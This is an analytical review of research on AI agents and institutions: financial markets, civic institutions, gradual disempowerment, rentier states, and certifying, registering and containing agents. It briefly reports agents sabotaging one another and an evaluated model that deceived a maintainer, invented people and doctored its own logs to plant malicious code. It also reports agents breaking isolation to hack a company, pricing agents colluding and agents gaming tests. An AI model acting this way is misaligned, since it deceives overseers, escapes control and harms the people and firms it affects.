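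Economists have long studied asymmetric information, in which one party knows facts that the other doesn't. Two bond traders may disagree about whether interest rates will rise, but both know what a rise is and what it does to bonds. Brunnermeier is concerned with asymmetric understanding, in which one party can predict how a second will respond, but the second party's best account of the first is systematically wrong. AI agents learn how people think from a vast record of human writing. People can record every calculation inside a model and still be unable to turn those calculations into reasons they understand, and the model's own explanation also has to be checked.

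He illustrates the idea with the board game Go. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators at first thought was a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win the game.

The argument about prices is that investors learn less from them when they don't know how traders respond to news. Suppose a share trades at 100, and everyone knows that traders push its price down by 1 for each unit of bad news they privately hold. A fall to 97 then reveals three units of bad news. But if AI traders might push the price down by between 0.5 and 3 per unit, the same fall could mean anything from one to six units. Investors who can't tell why a price fell are reluctant to buy, so there is less buying to slow the fall, and some investors leave the market.

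Hayek's baker is less exposed than this investor, because a baker only needs to know the price of flour. A central bank is more exposed. It directly sets a short-term interest rate and explains how it will respond to economic news. Traders form expectations, and their trades move the long-term rates that households and firms pay. The bank then studies those rates to learn what traders know.

Part of what a central bank sees in markets is a reaction to its own statements. To separate that reaction from other information, the bank has to know how traders interpret what it says, and it might not know this about AI traders. AI traders, meanwhile, can study every speech and past decision the bank has made. Clear communication has helped markets carry out the bank's policy, but it would then also help traders plan against it. For example, large investors might borrow so heavily that a rise in interest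 rates would cause a financial crisis, and count on the bank not to raise them.

One of Brunnermeier's remedies is to divide financial markets. Slow, simple orders would have their own venue, separate from fast trading by AI. If the AI venue failed, regulators could move essential trading to the slower one, where people would have kept their skills. The drawback is that each venue would have fewer buyers and sellers in normal times. It would also be hard to keep AI's influence out of the slower venue, because a person can type in whatever an AI adviser recommends.

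Brunnermeier also wants simpler rules. Suppose a regulator makes banks hold 2 euros of their own money for every 100 in assets that score as safe, and 8 for every 100 in assets that score as risky. An AI agent can search for risky assets that score as safe. A flat requirement of 5 euros per 100 leaves no score to exploit. It also treats safe and risky lending alike, a drawback he accepts.

Brunnermeier's last proposal concerns strategic ambiguity. Central banks have often been deliberately vague about whom they would rescue in a crisis, so that nobody could count on help. AI agents may infer the hidden rule from past rescues, in which case the vagueness misleads only people. He thinks ambiguity would survive only as real randomness within announced limits.

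These last two remedies work only if the central bank is willing to stick to them. A simple rule is easy to predict, but it deters reckless borrowing only if traders believe the bank will follow it in a crisis. Brunnermeier himself says that promises not to rescue have not been credible. It is also hard to imagine officials letting a random draw decide whether a large bank survives.

Nearly all of this is theory, and Brunnermeier calls his policy sketch speculative. He presents no measurements showing that AI trading has made prices less informative. The flash crashes he mentions do show that fast trading can leave people unable, for a while, to understand what is happening.

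It is also unclear how much people need to understand. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and scientists explained how it works only in 1971, but its effects were stable enough for doctors to use it safely. Brunnermeier replies that a trading agent may adapt to the people who use it, whereas aspirin doesn't. Commentators eventually understood the logic of AlphaGo's move, and human players became better and more inventive. But Go's rules stayed the same while they studied, whereas a trading agent's owner may replace it before analysts have understood it.

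### Courts, universities and the press

Brunnermeier focuses mainly on AI agents as trading partners. The legal scholars Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, think AI is dangerous even when an organisation uses it as intended. They use "institutions" to mean the norms and values that people share across a field such as law or education, which is close to North's informal constraints. They argue that three things hold civic institutions together and that AI weakens all three.

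The first is expertise, which people gain by doing the work and then pass on to others. If AI does the work, fewer people learn enough to check it or to adapt it when circumstances change.

Decisions must also be open to challenge. When an insurer's AI filter rejects a medical bill, the patient may learn only that treatment now costs more, and without a reason has little to argue against. Organisations also need insiders who object. Hartzog and Silbey recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile attack that turned out to be a system error.

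The third is human contact, through which colleagues learn to handle disagreement and come to trust one another. In a survey that Hartzog and Silbey cite, 42% of people who had received poor AI-generated work from a colleague saw that colleague as less trustworthy afterwards.

They conclude that current AI systems are a "death sentence for civic institutions". The evidence doesn't support such a strong claim. The survey measured what people thought of their colleagues, and no organisation in it had collapsed. Some of the research they cite on declining skills relies on workers' own reports. The worry about expertise is still reasonable. Brunnermeier cites the mathematician Terence Tao, who observes that AI is getting better at producing and verifying proofs but is weak at explaining them, so a proof can be correct without any mathematician having learned from it.

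Hartzog and Silbey's claims that AI systems can't choose to defy established norms and rarely produce original ideas have held up poorly. The Claude agents that sabotaged one another broke norms freely, and AlphaGo's move was original. Neither, however, put itself at risk to prevent a disaster, as Petrov did.

In a reply summarised in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University's law school, says Hartzog and Silbey seem to be comparing AI with courts and universities as they ought to work. Someone who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help. Perlman's point matters, but it doesn't answer Hartzog and Silbey's whole argument, because AI could help each such person while leaving fewer lawyers able to spot its mistakes.

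Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, notes that trust in institutions and respect for their hierarchies were falling well before AI. He thinks AI is accelerating that decline. In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus admires Hartzog and Silbey's paper but thinks its criticism applies to current generative AI rather than to every possible kind.

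Institutions have also absorbed new technology before. Newspapers survived the move from typesetting machines to computers, though Horwitz recalls that a strike against the change helped to close four of them. The comparison is limited because a typesetting computer doesn't decide what to print. The scholarly debate over Hartzog and Silbey's paper is a more relevant test, though a small one. Perlman says that he conceived nearly all the points in his reply but that Claude helped greatly with drafting it, and other scholars still read it and argued with it as usual.

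Brunnermeier describes a harder test, an evaluation that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026. The agents had internet access, and the institute had switched off their developers' safeguards against hacking. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It invented people to pressure a maintainer and edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but the maintainer refused the code.

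The project's ordinary rule that a maintainer must approve each change stopped a capable and dishonest participant. This is evidence against the prediction that AI will destroy institutions wherever it appears. But it fits Hartzog and Silbey's account of what sustains institutions, since the attack failed at a step where a person could examine the code and reject it. One refusal doesn't show how often maintainers would resist, especially if they were as overloaded as curl's.

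## Political institutions that depend on human cooperation

Governments and firms need the cooperation of large numbers of people, who do the work, pay the taxes, serve as soldiers and officials, and buy what firms sell. In each of these roles, people can refuse, strike, leave or tell a journalist what they have seen.

In March 1920, rebel troops occupied the government quarter of Berlin and installed a civil servant, Wolfgang Kapp, as chancellor. Trade unions called a general strike, trains stopped running, and many officials ignored Kapp's orders. He gave up within five days. The coup violated the German constitution, but stopping it required people to refuse to work for the rebels.

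This kind of pressure is usually less dramatic, as when a strike reduces a government's tax revenue. Suppose a government collects 100 billion euros a year, 60 billion of it from taxes on wages. If half the workforce strikes for two months, the government loses 5 billion in wage tax. Meeting the strikers' demand would cost 3 billion, so it is cheaper to give in. Now suppose AI does most of the work, wage taxes bring in only 12 billion, and taxes on AI profits make up the difference. The same strike costs the government 1 billion, which is less than the cost of meeting the demand, so it can wait. The workers still have the same legal right to strike and can still vote the government out, but the strike no longer costs the government enough to make giving in the cheaper choice.

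### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies this reasoning to the economy, culture and the state. People steer all three deliberately, for instance by voting or boycotting a company. They also steer them without trying, because none has been able to run without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. AI could remove it even if each system did what its user asked, because firms and states that insisted on using people might fall behind those that used AI instead.

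In the American economy, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Human wants therefore drive most demand, and human abilities drive most supply. If AI takes over the work, wages will largely disappear, and people will lose most of their influence as customers as well as workers. The change could speed itself up, since students will avoid training for jobs they expect AI to take, leaving employers fewer people to hire. People might still live well on dividends or state payments while making fewer and fewer of the decisions, or, in a worse outcome, AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy.

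The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas and customs spread from person to person, so those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them, which set a rough limit on how harmful a lasting ideology could be. If AI systems can create ideas and pass them on, an idea can survive without healthy followers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an otherwise critical post, accepts this point. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example, "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its conversations, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies.

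Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that governments became more responsive because they needed people's labour, taxes and military service. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and they may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. An automated police force would remove that risk. AI could also draft and interpret laws in such detail that citizens would need another AI system to challenge them, and elections might continue while these changes took place.

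Even a healthy state may make its citizens more dependent on it when it repairs a damaged economy. Suppose voters who have lost their jobs persuade the government to tax AI companies and pay every household an income. A household that used to pay 8,000 euros a year in tax now receives 25,000. This solves its money problem, but it no longer has taxes to withhold from the government, and the government can threaten to withhold the 25,000. The household's safety now depends entirely on the state's goodwill, just as the state needs its citizens less. Meanwhile, the AI companies can spend part of their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Regulating AI-made culture would also give officials more control over what citizens read and watch.

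The argument depends on AI becoming good enough to replace people in almost every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress. It is also unclear who would receive the power that ordinary people lose. If AI agents reliably obey their owners, the power goes to the owners, and the result is rule by a few people rather than the disempowerment of humanity. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI may work too fast and on too large a scale for any owner to supervise. That is possible, but it doesn't follow from workers' loss of bargaining power.

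### What oil states can and can't show

Some governments already get most of their revenue from sources other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of their examples depend on oil. According to the theory, a government that collects little tax faces fewer demands for a say in its spending and can buy the loyalty of the army and other powerful groups.

The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They followed countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and found that growing oil income did not generally make a country less democratic. Ross's pattern could have arisen because some oil-dependent countries were already undemocratic for other reasons. Jørgen Andersen and Ross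 replied in 2014 that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took over the industry from foreign companies and began to keep far more of the money. The question remains open. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one.

*Position* (2026) applies the comparison to governments that would depend on AI revenue, and argues for taxing AI use before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. It says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have used oil money to give citizens public jobs and subsidies. Their example is more useful as a warning that a government can keep people comfortable without letting them vote it out.

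AI revenue might do more damage than oil revenue because oil states still need human soldiers, police and officials. It might also do less, because many oil states had weak elections and courts when the money arrived, whereas some of the countries leading in AI have had elections and courts for centuries.

### Myerson on concentrated power

The economist Roger Myerson, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize with Hurwicz, comes to a similar worry by looking at jobs. His *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides workers into two groups that became visible during the pandemic. "Networkers" could work from home, while "caretakers" had to be there in person to look after something or someone. A networker receives text, data and images, thinks about them, and sends out new ones. Developers can in principle train AI to do any such job if they have enough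 examples of experts doing it.

Motors replaced muscle power, but electric communication made people who process information more useful, and over the twentieth century a growing share of humanity moved into such work. Myerson suggests that this large, literate middle class may have helped democracy to spread. AI could reverse this shift by pushing people back towards local caretaking jobs. It could also make big organisations cheaper to run, so that fewer people would control larger organisations.

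One of his remedies is a tax on AI to subsidise education. If employers pay less for human intelligence, people have less reason to invest in their own. Firms may also prefer investing in AI to training employees, who can then ask for a raise. The subsidies would matter most in places where so many jobs disappear that children grow up without seeing adults at work. They could help people keep their skills but wouldn't restore their bargaining power, since educated people whose work nobody needs can't strike effectively. The tax would also make the government's budget depend more on AI, as in the oil comparison.

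Myerson also wants to reinforce the local foundations of political institutions and encourage higher safety standards even without formal regulation, and he wants the countries that adopt AI first to be the most cautious. His earlier work explains the emphasis on local politics. In *Local Politics in Nations and Empires*, Myerson (2024) argued that property rights have depended on recognition by communities and their leaders since before states existed. In a newspaper column, *Hay que exigir a Putin que restablezca la democracia local en Rusia*, he recalls that competitive regional elections in 1990 started a demand for accountability that spread upwards and ended in the dissolution of the Soviet Union. When Vladimir Putin set out to restore authoritarian rule after 2000, he began by dismantling local democracy.

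Local communities can still obstruct AI companies by refusing to cooperate. According to The Nation's opinion article *The Midterms Are Over, and We Won*, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American data-centre projects in the first quarter of 2026. Data centres need land, water and electricity, which communities can withhold, although a company can often build in another town.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* predicts that AI will undermine the advantages of scale that produced centralised regulation, and that local and private groups will again provide schooling, insurance and security, as they did in the nineteenth century. That would disperse power rather than concentrate it, though perhaps not equally, because private guards work for whoever can pay them.

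### Who would enforce people's rights?

Critics of the disempowerment argument point out that many people are secure today although no employer needs them. Pensioners live on savings and state payments, and shareholders collect dividends from companies they know nothing about. Hanson relies on the same observation when he compares future humans to pensioners abroad. Arbel and colleagues add that someone must receive the profits from automation, that governments can direct part of them to people who lose their jobs, and that people will keep the power to vote and regulate AI.

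These examples show that rights can outlast economic usefulness, but in each one other people enforce the rights. A judge who protects a pensioner's savings expects to retire one day and may have retired parents. If AI agents replace the judge, the bailiff and the police officer, the pensioner's savings are only as safe as the instructions those agents follow. Myerson warns that a constitution can fail if a leader who breaks its norms can still get enough support to stay in power. Until now, that support had to come from many people. Even a constitution designed for knaves relies on some of them to check the others.

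Property rights also protect what people own but not their share of total wealth. Suppose households own half of a country's wealth in assets that don't grow, while the other half, invested in AI, grows by 20% a year. After ten years the households own about 14% of the total. Nobody has taken anything from them, but the AI investors can outbid them for land and outspend them in politics. Owning shares in AI companies would prevent this, provided ordinary people can buy them early enough.

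Another reply is that AI representatives could strengthen citizens. The economist Lionel Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, describes citizens whose agents check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' earlier statements, which now takes time and expertise. He contrasts this with constant surveillance, as in George Orwell's *1984*. An agent might also help five thousand tenants with the same complaint find one another. This would help citizens as long as politicians need votes and landlords need rent. Once they don't, people would be better informed about what is happening to them but no better able to change it.

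*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* illustrates the problem with monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a city where humans make all the important decisions. Some have human representatives who sincerely argue for them, but even the best advocate needs a court or council willing to listen. It also considers whether AI diplomats would end an arms race between neighbouring communities or make it worse by committing to ever cleverer threats.

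Sincere representation may be hard to maintain as well. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent agents. Those teams might win because they are faster, even as their work drifts away from what people value, and this could begin long before any agent acts alone.

States and firms will go on competing, but competition protects people only while rivals want them as workers, taxpayers or customers. A ruler who mistreats engineers may lose them to a neighbour, and a shop that cheats its customers may lose them to a rival. If states compete for chips and electricity instead of people, a government may do better by giving farmland to a data centre. Kulveit and colleagues list competition between states among the forces that would push governments to hand over more functions to AI.

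All these replies are more convincing if some people remain in government. *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 essay by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi for the Knight First Amendment Institute, denies that even human-level AI promises a truly post-human bureaucracy. If that is right, some officials will still be able to refuse an order. How much protection they give would depend on their role. A clerk who approves whatever the system recommends gives much less protection than an officer whose consent the police need before they can shoot.

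### Replacing officials is different from replacing voters

The consequences depend on whose place AI takes.

| People replaced | What they could do | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Strike or change employer | Votes, property and officials who may refuse |
| Soldiers, police and officials | Refuse orders or leak information | Votes and court rulings, if the AI agents obey them |
| Owners | Dismiss managers and redirect investment | Regulation, strikes and customers' choices |
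| Voters | Remove the government | Strikes and officials who may refuse |

A ministry can replace its clerks with software without any change to the constitution. Voters keep all their formal power, but the government needs fewer people to carry out an unlawful order. Giving AI systems votes would require an open change in the law, which people could anticipate and oppose. It would also be more drastic, because in a town of 10,000 voters, whoever could register 10,001 copies of an agent would control every election. Property rights for AI systems raise a similar problem in companies, where shares usually carry votes.

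Delegation can blur this distinction. A citizen who lets an AI representative fill in the ballot keeps the legal right to vote, as does a shareholder whose agent votes at company meetings. If most of them stop checking how their agents vote, the agents' developers could influence the result without any change in the law. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes depending on AI from losing power to it, because people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. Disempowerment is permanent, on this account, only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back.

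### What would count as early evidence

This debate has so far consisted almost entirely of argument and analogy. Nobody has observed a state that stopped needing its people, and even oil states still need many of theirs.

Surveillance is the closest thing to a direct test of whether AI can make a government less dependent on people's cooperation. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni notes in *Does AI bolster or undercut democracy?* that watching a whole population used to require large numbers of human informants. He cites a study of China by Martin Beraja and three colleagues in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, which found that local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. This supports that step of the argument, but China was already an autocracy when it bought the technology, so the study doesn't show whether AI would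 turn a democracy into one.

Tax records could provide an early sign. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) note that advanced economies rely mainly on taxing income from work and, to a lesser extent, on taxing consumption, and that AI may erode both just when the need for redistribution is greatest. Kulveit and colleagues would also track AI's share of national output, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much AI spends without human supervision, and how much popular culture people create. They suggest using the complexity of legislation as a rough measure of whether citizens can still understand the law.

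Most of these figures measure how much institutions still need people. Researchers would also have to find out whether governments and firms start to ignore people once they need them less. They could compare regions where wage tax revenue falls quickly with similar regions where it doesn't, and see whether policy follows public opinion less closely in the first group. They could check whether strikes fail more often in industries that have automated most of their work. They could learn especially much from a city that tries, after a scandal, to take decisions on housing benefit back from an AI system. If the city had dismissed the staff who knew how to make those decisions, a council vote might not be enough to return them to human control.

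## Adapting the agents, amending the rules or building new institutions

Suppose AI agents now make most of the bookings at the popular restaurant, and many still reserve tables at five places and cancel four. The owner could accept bookings only from agents that have passed a test of how they book. Or the owner could let any agent book, as long as it identifies its guest and each guest holds only one table an evening. The owner could also set aside ten tables for agents and keep the rest for people who book without one. Or the restaurant could replace ordinary bookings with a new system, such as a market in which agents trade reservations until the doors open.

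Most institutions have versions of these four options.

| Response | What it changes | Main cost | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify the agents | How agents behave | Testing, and retesting after updates | Agents behave in use as they did in the test |
| Add infrastructure | What others know about an agent, and how much it can do | Identity checks, lost privacy and the effort of getting everyone to join | The old rules work once somebody answers for each agent |
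| Separate the markets | Who deals with whom | Fewer trading partners on each side | Somebody can control the border |
| Design new institutions | The rules themselves | Everyone has to learn them, and some will fail | Designers can find out how agents will respond |

Operators can combine these approaches. According to *The Market Is the Reward*, the first live agent marketplaces already pair tests of agents with rules on registration, rate limits and failed deals.

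### Certifying agents

Riemer and colleagues argue in detail for certifying pricing agents, which may keep prices high without leaving evidence that anyone intended it. They don't design a full certificate, but they list what it would need. Examiners would keep the test markets off the public internet and change them often, so that developers couldn't train agents for the test. They would measure prices and profits and ignore the agent's stated reasons. Low profits alone would not be enough to pass, because an agent can also earn little by pricing badly. Examiners would test each agent against copies of itself, agents known to collude and agents known to compete. The certificate would cover one fixed set of instructions, and would lapse if the firm added to them or retrained the model.

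That last condition makes sense because harmless-looking wording changed prices in Fish and colleagues' experiment, but it could be expensive. A firm selling 20 products in 10 countries might need 200 narrow certificates, and 800 tests a year if it updated its model every quarter. Riemer and colleagues see some hope for broader certificates because their method of making agents compete also worked at other price levels and with another family of models. But changes that are easy to make inside a model may also be easy to reverse.

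An agent might also recognise that it is being tested and compete only during the test. Riemer and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which diesel cars met emissions limits in the laboratory but not on the road. An agent's written reasoning may not show that it has noticed the test, so they suggest looking for signs inside the model.

Others might prefer to let agents in gradually, monitor them and punish violations afterwards. Riemer and colleagues answer that authorities can't punish violations they can't identify. This argument works well for tacit collusion but poorly for the restaurant, whose owner can see which guests cancelled. Advance certification seems most useful where harm is hard to detect or undo.

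A certificate's reliability also depends on who issues it. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking anything. A 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman found that websites with TRUSTe's seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without it, perhaps because bad sites had the most to gain from looking safe.

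### Identity, registration and limits

Chan and colleagues compare training an agent to training a driver. Roads also need traffic lights and speed cameras, however good the drivers are. They propose similar systems outside the agent, which they call agent infrastructure, including tools for issuing and checking certificates.

One such system would tie each agent to a person or company, as a licence plate ties a car to its owner. A seller might learn only that a real person is responsible for the agent, while a court could find out who. Each running copy would also have its own identifier, linked to any helpers it creates. Websites could give agents a separate interface and, if a malicious instruction began spreading between agents, shut it down while continuing to serve people.

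Other tools would repair damage. If hidden text on a web page made the student's agent buy the wrong bicycle, a rollback system would cancel the sale. But sellers could then no longer count on a sale being final, and the student, able to reverse anything, would have less reason to watch the agent. Chan and colleagues suggest treating rollbacks like insurance, so that users pay a premium or part of each loss.

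A company can benefit from rollbacks even if no other company offers them, but an identifier is useful only if others ask for it. Arbel and colleagues would therefore legally require an agent to present its company registration before any economically significant act. Businesses would have to check the registration, and might share liability if they didn't. The legal scholar Kevin Werbach relies more on rewards, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Under his proposal, basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. A higher tier records its function, responsible operator, access to data and degree of autonomy, and gives the operator legal protections in return.

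Registering an agent doesn't make it trustworthy. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for open registries of AI agents, has been in use on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. It provides for identities, customer ratings and independent checks of agents' work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that none of the networks it studied had a working registry for the independent checks. It also explains that each identity is a token its owner can transfer, so a buyer may be able to acquire a good record with it. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that a single perfect rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above a typical threshold for trust. An agent's owner could supply that rating from a second account.

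Identification does make limits more practical. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that websites limit how often agents can make requests instead of blocking them. Anonymous agents would get the same limited free access as anonymous people, and agents that log in would get whatever their users have paid for. Websites would ban agents only for malicious behaviour. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) would ordinarily entitle people to use online services through an agent, provided the agent discloses whom it acts for and why. Under that rule, Perplexity's shopping agent could probably use Amazon's store, but it couldn't pose as a person using an ordinary browser.

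Because agents are easy to copy, such limits have to apply to each principal rather than to each agent. Chan and colleagues warn that the identity checks this requires can discourage whistleblowers.

### Separate markets for AI agents

*Virtual Agent Economies*, by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. These economies may be designed or emerge spontaneously, and they vary in permeability, the extent to which they and the human economy can affect each other.

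| Origin | Permeable | Nearly impermeable |
|---|---|---|
| Designed | Agents buy computing time in their own currency, which owners can exchange for euros | Agents trade with play money in a test |
| Emergent | Agents shop on ordinary websites | Agents barter among themselves because dealing with people is impractical |

Tomašev and colleagues expect an emergent and permeable agent economy by default, which amounts to agents joining the existing economy. They want designers to make it less permeable so that a crash among agents doesn't spread. But they accept that a fully sealed economy would be useless, because its agents could do nothing for anyone outside it.

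A separate currency is one way to partly insulate people. A daily limit on exchanging it for euros could slow a panic, though it wouldn't protect a firm that had counted its balance as savings. The currency could also make bargaining fairer. If every user's agent received 100 units to bid for computing time and data, a landlord and a tenant would start with equal budgets. Tomašev and colleagues take this idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose test of a fair division is that nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own. They acknowledge that a more capable agent might still spend its 100 units better, and that people without agents would need some other way to take part.

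No single marketplace controls how permeable the whole economy is to AI agents, and a marketplace that excludes them may lose business to one that admits them. Separating agents from people also leaves fewer buyers and sellers in each market, which is the drawback of Brunnermeier's divided financial venues.

An impermeable market also has to keep its own agents from crossing its border. Törnberg describes an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation but found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation was not a market, but a designer of impermeable markets would face the same difficulty in containing agents.

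### Institutions designed for AI agents

Gurney and Morstatter argue that human institutions are only a sample from a much larger space of possible ones. People have created many markets, firms and contracts, but always for participants who have private minds, can't copy a skill and remain one person for life. They therefore treat this record as a single observation in the respects that matter for AI agents.

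In their simulation of copied route planners, the work was the same under all three sets of rules, but ownership, duties and payment differed.

| What the rules treat a copy as | Who owns the copied skill | Who owes the work | Who receives the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| New supplier | The copy | The copy | The copy |
| Licensed capacity | The original supplier | A temporary helper with no account | The original supplier |
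| Successor | The copy | The original and its copies jointly | Whichever of them does the work |

The simulation shows that a computer can carry out all three sets of rules. Gurney and Morstatter say it provides no evidence about efficiency, incentives or realism. The simulation's set-up included the copying, so no supplier had to decide whether to allow it. In practice, a supplier might license its skill but refuse to create a rival that keeps its own earnings. A test of incentives would have to let suppliers make that choice.

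Gurney and Morstatter also accept that a careful search might keep leading back to familiar institutions. That would be evidence that these institutions work for reasons deeper than human limitations.

Törnberg starts from what social scientists already know about human institutions and derives seven principles, which he applies to science done by AI agents.

- **Reciprocal contributions:** those who submit papers also review them.
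- **Accountable authority:** editors record reasons for their decisions, and authors can appeal.
- **Separate functions:** one judgement covers whether a finding is sound, and another covers how much attention it deserves.
- **Independent views:** reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, different models, and write their assessments before seeing one another's.
- **Criticism and correction:** replications and challenges earn rewards after publication.
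- **Human direction:** people set the goals and acceptable risks, and agents choose the methods.
- **Adaptation:** operators watch how the rules work in practice and revise them.

Törnberg has built the first five into MoltJournal, a journal to which research agents submit papers through a software interface. Its rules are machine-readable, a public log records decisions, and a lasting operator is accountable for each agent. He discloses that he designed and runs the journal, and presents it as an illustration. He doesn't report whether it produces better science than an ordinary journal would with the same agents.

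Most of these principles would also improve a journal for people, but institutions may have to enforce them differently for AI agents. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Institutional AI* that human institutions also draw on conscience, emotion and concern for reputation. They want institutions for AI agents to rely only on explicit mechanisms that others can verify.

In a companion paper, Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested enforcement in a simulated market where LLM agents could collude by dividing products between them. Collusion fell more when the system enforced rules during trading than when the agents' instructions banned it. Enforcement had less effect in Riemer and colleagues' pricing market, where another LLM acted as a warden and imposed fines, usually worth a few per cent of profits. Collusion changed little and sometimes didn't fall at all. Riemer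 and colleagues note that profits stayed above the competitive level in both studies.

### The case for designing everything together

*The Market Is the Reward*, by Yankai Chen and colleagues, argues that operators should design a market's functions together. Their simulated market in contracts on dataset releases has four such functions: gathering evidence, offering to trade, deciding how contracts settle, and matching orders. In the separate design, each function pursues its own objective. The evidence gatherer maximises reports, for example, and the exchange maximises trading volume. In the joint design, all four serve one score,

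*J* = total improvement in forecasts − 0.5 × number of wrongly settled contracts.

A forecast's error is the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a contract starts at 50% and ends at 80%, and the dataset appears, the error falls from 0.25 to 0.04, which adds 0.21 to *J*.

With the same budget, joint design achieved an average *J* of 4.69, compared with 2.62 for separate design, and did better in 37 of 40 simulated worlds. When Chen and colleagues changed only the trading rule in the joint design from batch clearing back to continuous trading, *J* fell to 2.53, slightly below the separate design. Batch clearing therefore accounts for the whole gain, which makes the result less general than it looks. The separate design lacked batch clearing because the researchers assumed that an exchange seeking volume would choose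 continuous trading. An exchange that adopted batch clearing and changed nothing else might have done almost as well.

The researchers had also predicted that tuning evidence and settlement review together would help more as evidence became more useful for settling contracts, but it helped less.

Another result supports their case better. Replacing the offers to trade with ideal ones added 0.37 to *J* when it was the first improvement and nothing when it was the last. Better evidence added 0.09 when it came first and 0.33 when it came last. An operator who judges each improvement separately may therefore choose the wrong one. Chen and colleagues don't claim that the effects would be the same size in a real market, and they concede that existing rules should stay where certified agents do well enough under them.

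### An experiment to choose between the responses

Chen et al. and Törnberg propose similar experiments. Researchers would keep the agents the same and vary the rules, then keep the rules the same and compare populations of only people, only AI agents, and a mixture of both. Such comparisons are difficult with whole societies because countries with different laws also differ in wealth, history and much else. With AI agents, researchers can put the same models under each set of rules.

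The invented figures below show how the results could guide a resale website. They give the percentage of possible gains that each market captures.

| Rules | People only | AI agents only | Mixed | Mixed, certified agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 80 | 82 | 60 | 77 |
| Existing, with a cap on messages per principal | 80 | 82 | 78 | 79 |
| New rules written for agents | 62 | 93 | 65 | 66 |

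In this case the website has a problem only when people and agents mix. Certification or a cap would solve most of it, and using both would add little, so the website should choose the cheaper one. The new rules are worth having only in a separate market for agents, and only if enough agents would trade there. If the new rules had also captured 93% in the mixed market, the case for redesign would be much stronger.

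A fair test needs the same spending on computing, information and people's time in every cell. Otherwise, a market may look better only because more was spent on evidence. Chen and colleagues would also include an alternative without a market, such as averaging several forecasts, but they haven't yet tested one. Researchers would have to use real people and report their gains separately from the total. None of the six tests that Chen and colleagues set for their own proposal has yet used real people.

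Törnberg notes that experiments can measure whether agents keep to a goal, but not whether the goal is legitimate. Experiments may also be too short for informal practices to develop.

### Changing the rules too early or too late

Suppose a redesign costs *C*, and there is a chance *q* that agents will change so much within a year that the operator has to pay for it again. Waiting a year avoids that risk but allows harm *H* in the meantime. Acting now costs *C* + *qC* on average, and waiting costs *H* + *C*, so acting now is better if

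*H* > *qC*.

With *q* at 0.5, a message cap that costs 10,000 euros is worth introducing now if a year's delay would do more than 5,000 euros of harm. For a new legal status that costs 100 million euros, the threshold is 50 million. Cheap changes should therefore usually come first. The calculation assumes that the operator will know the right design after a year and can undo an early mistake. The second assumption fails if the change gives people a valuable right, because they will fight to keep it.

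Redesigning institutions early can also tailor them to agents that soon go out of use. Chan and colleagues think some tools, such as systems that bind agents to complex agreements, can wait because they are most useful once agents can negotiate and carry out such agreements.

The disadvantages of delay are harder to see. Chan and colleagues thought in 2025 that agents would have a reason to use separate entrances to websites because they had difficulty using pages designed for people. That reason weakens as agents get better at using ordinary pages. A standard also becomes harder to change once many companies have built on it, and firms that profit from the existing arrangement have more reason to defend it.

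Waiting can also make it impossible to collect the evidence needed to choose well. A website can measure how people trade with one another only while enough of them still trade for themselves. Recording this data now takes little effort and would give later experiments a human baseline.
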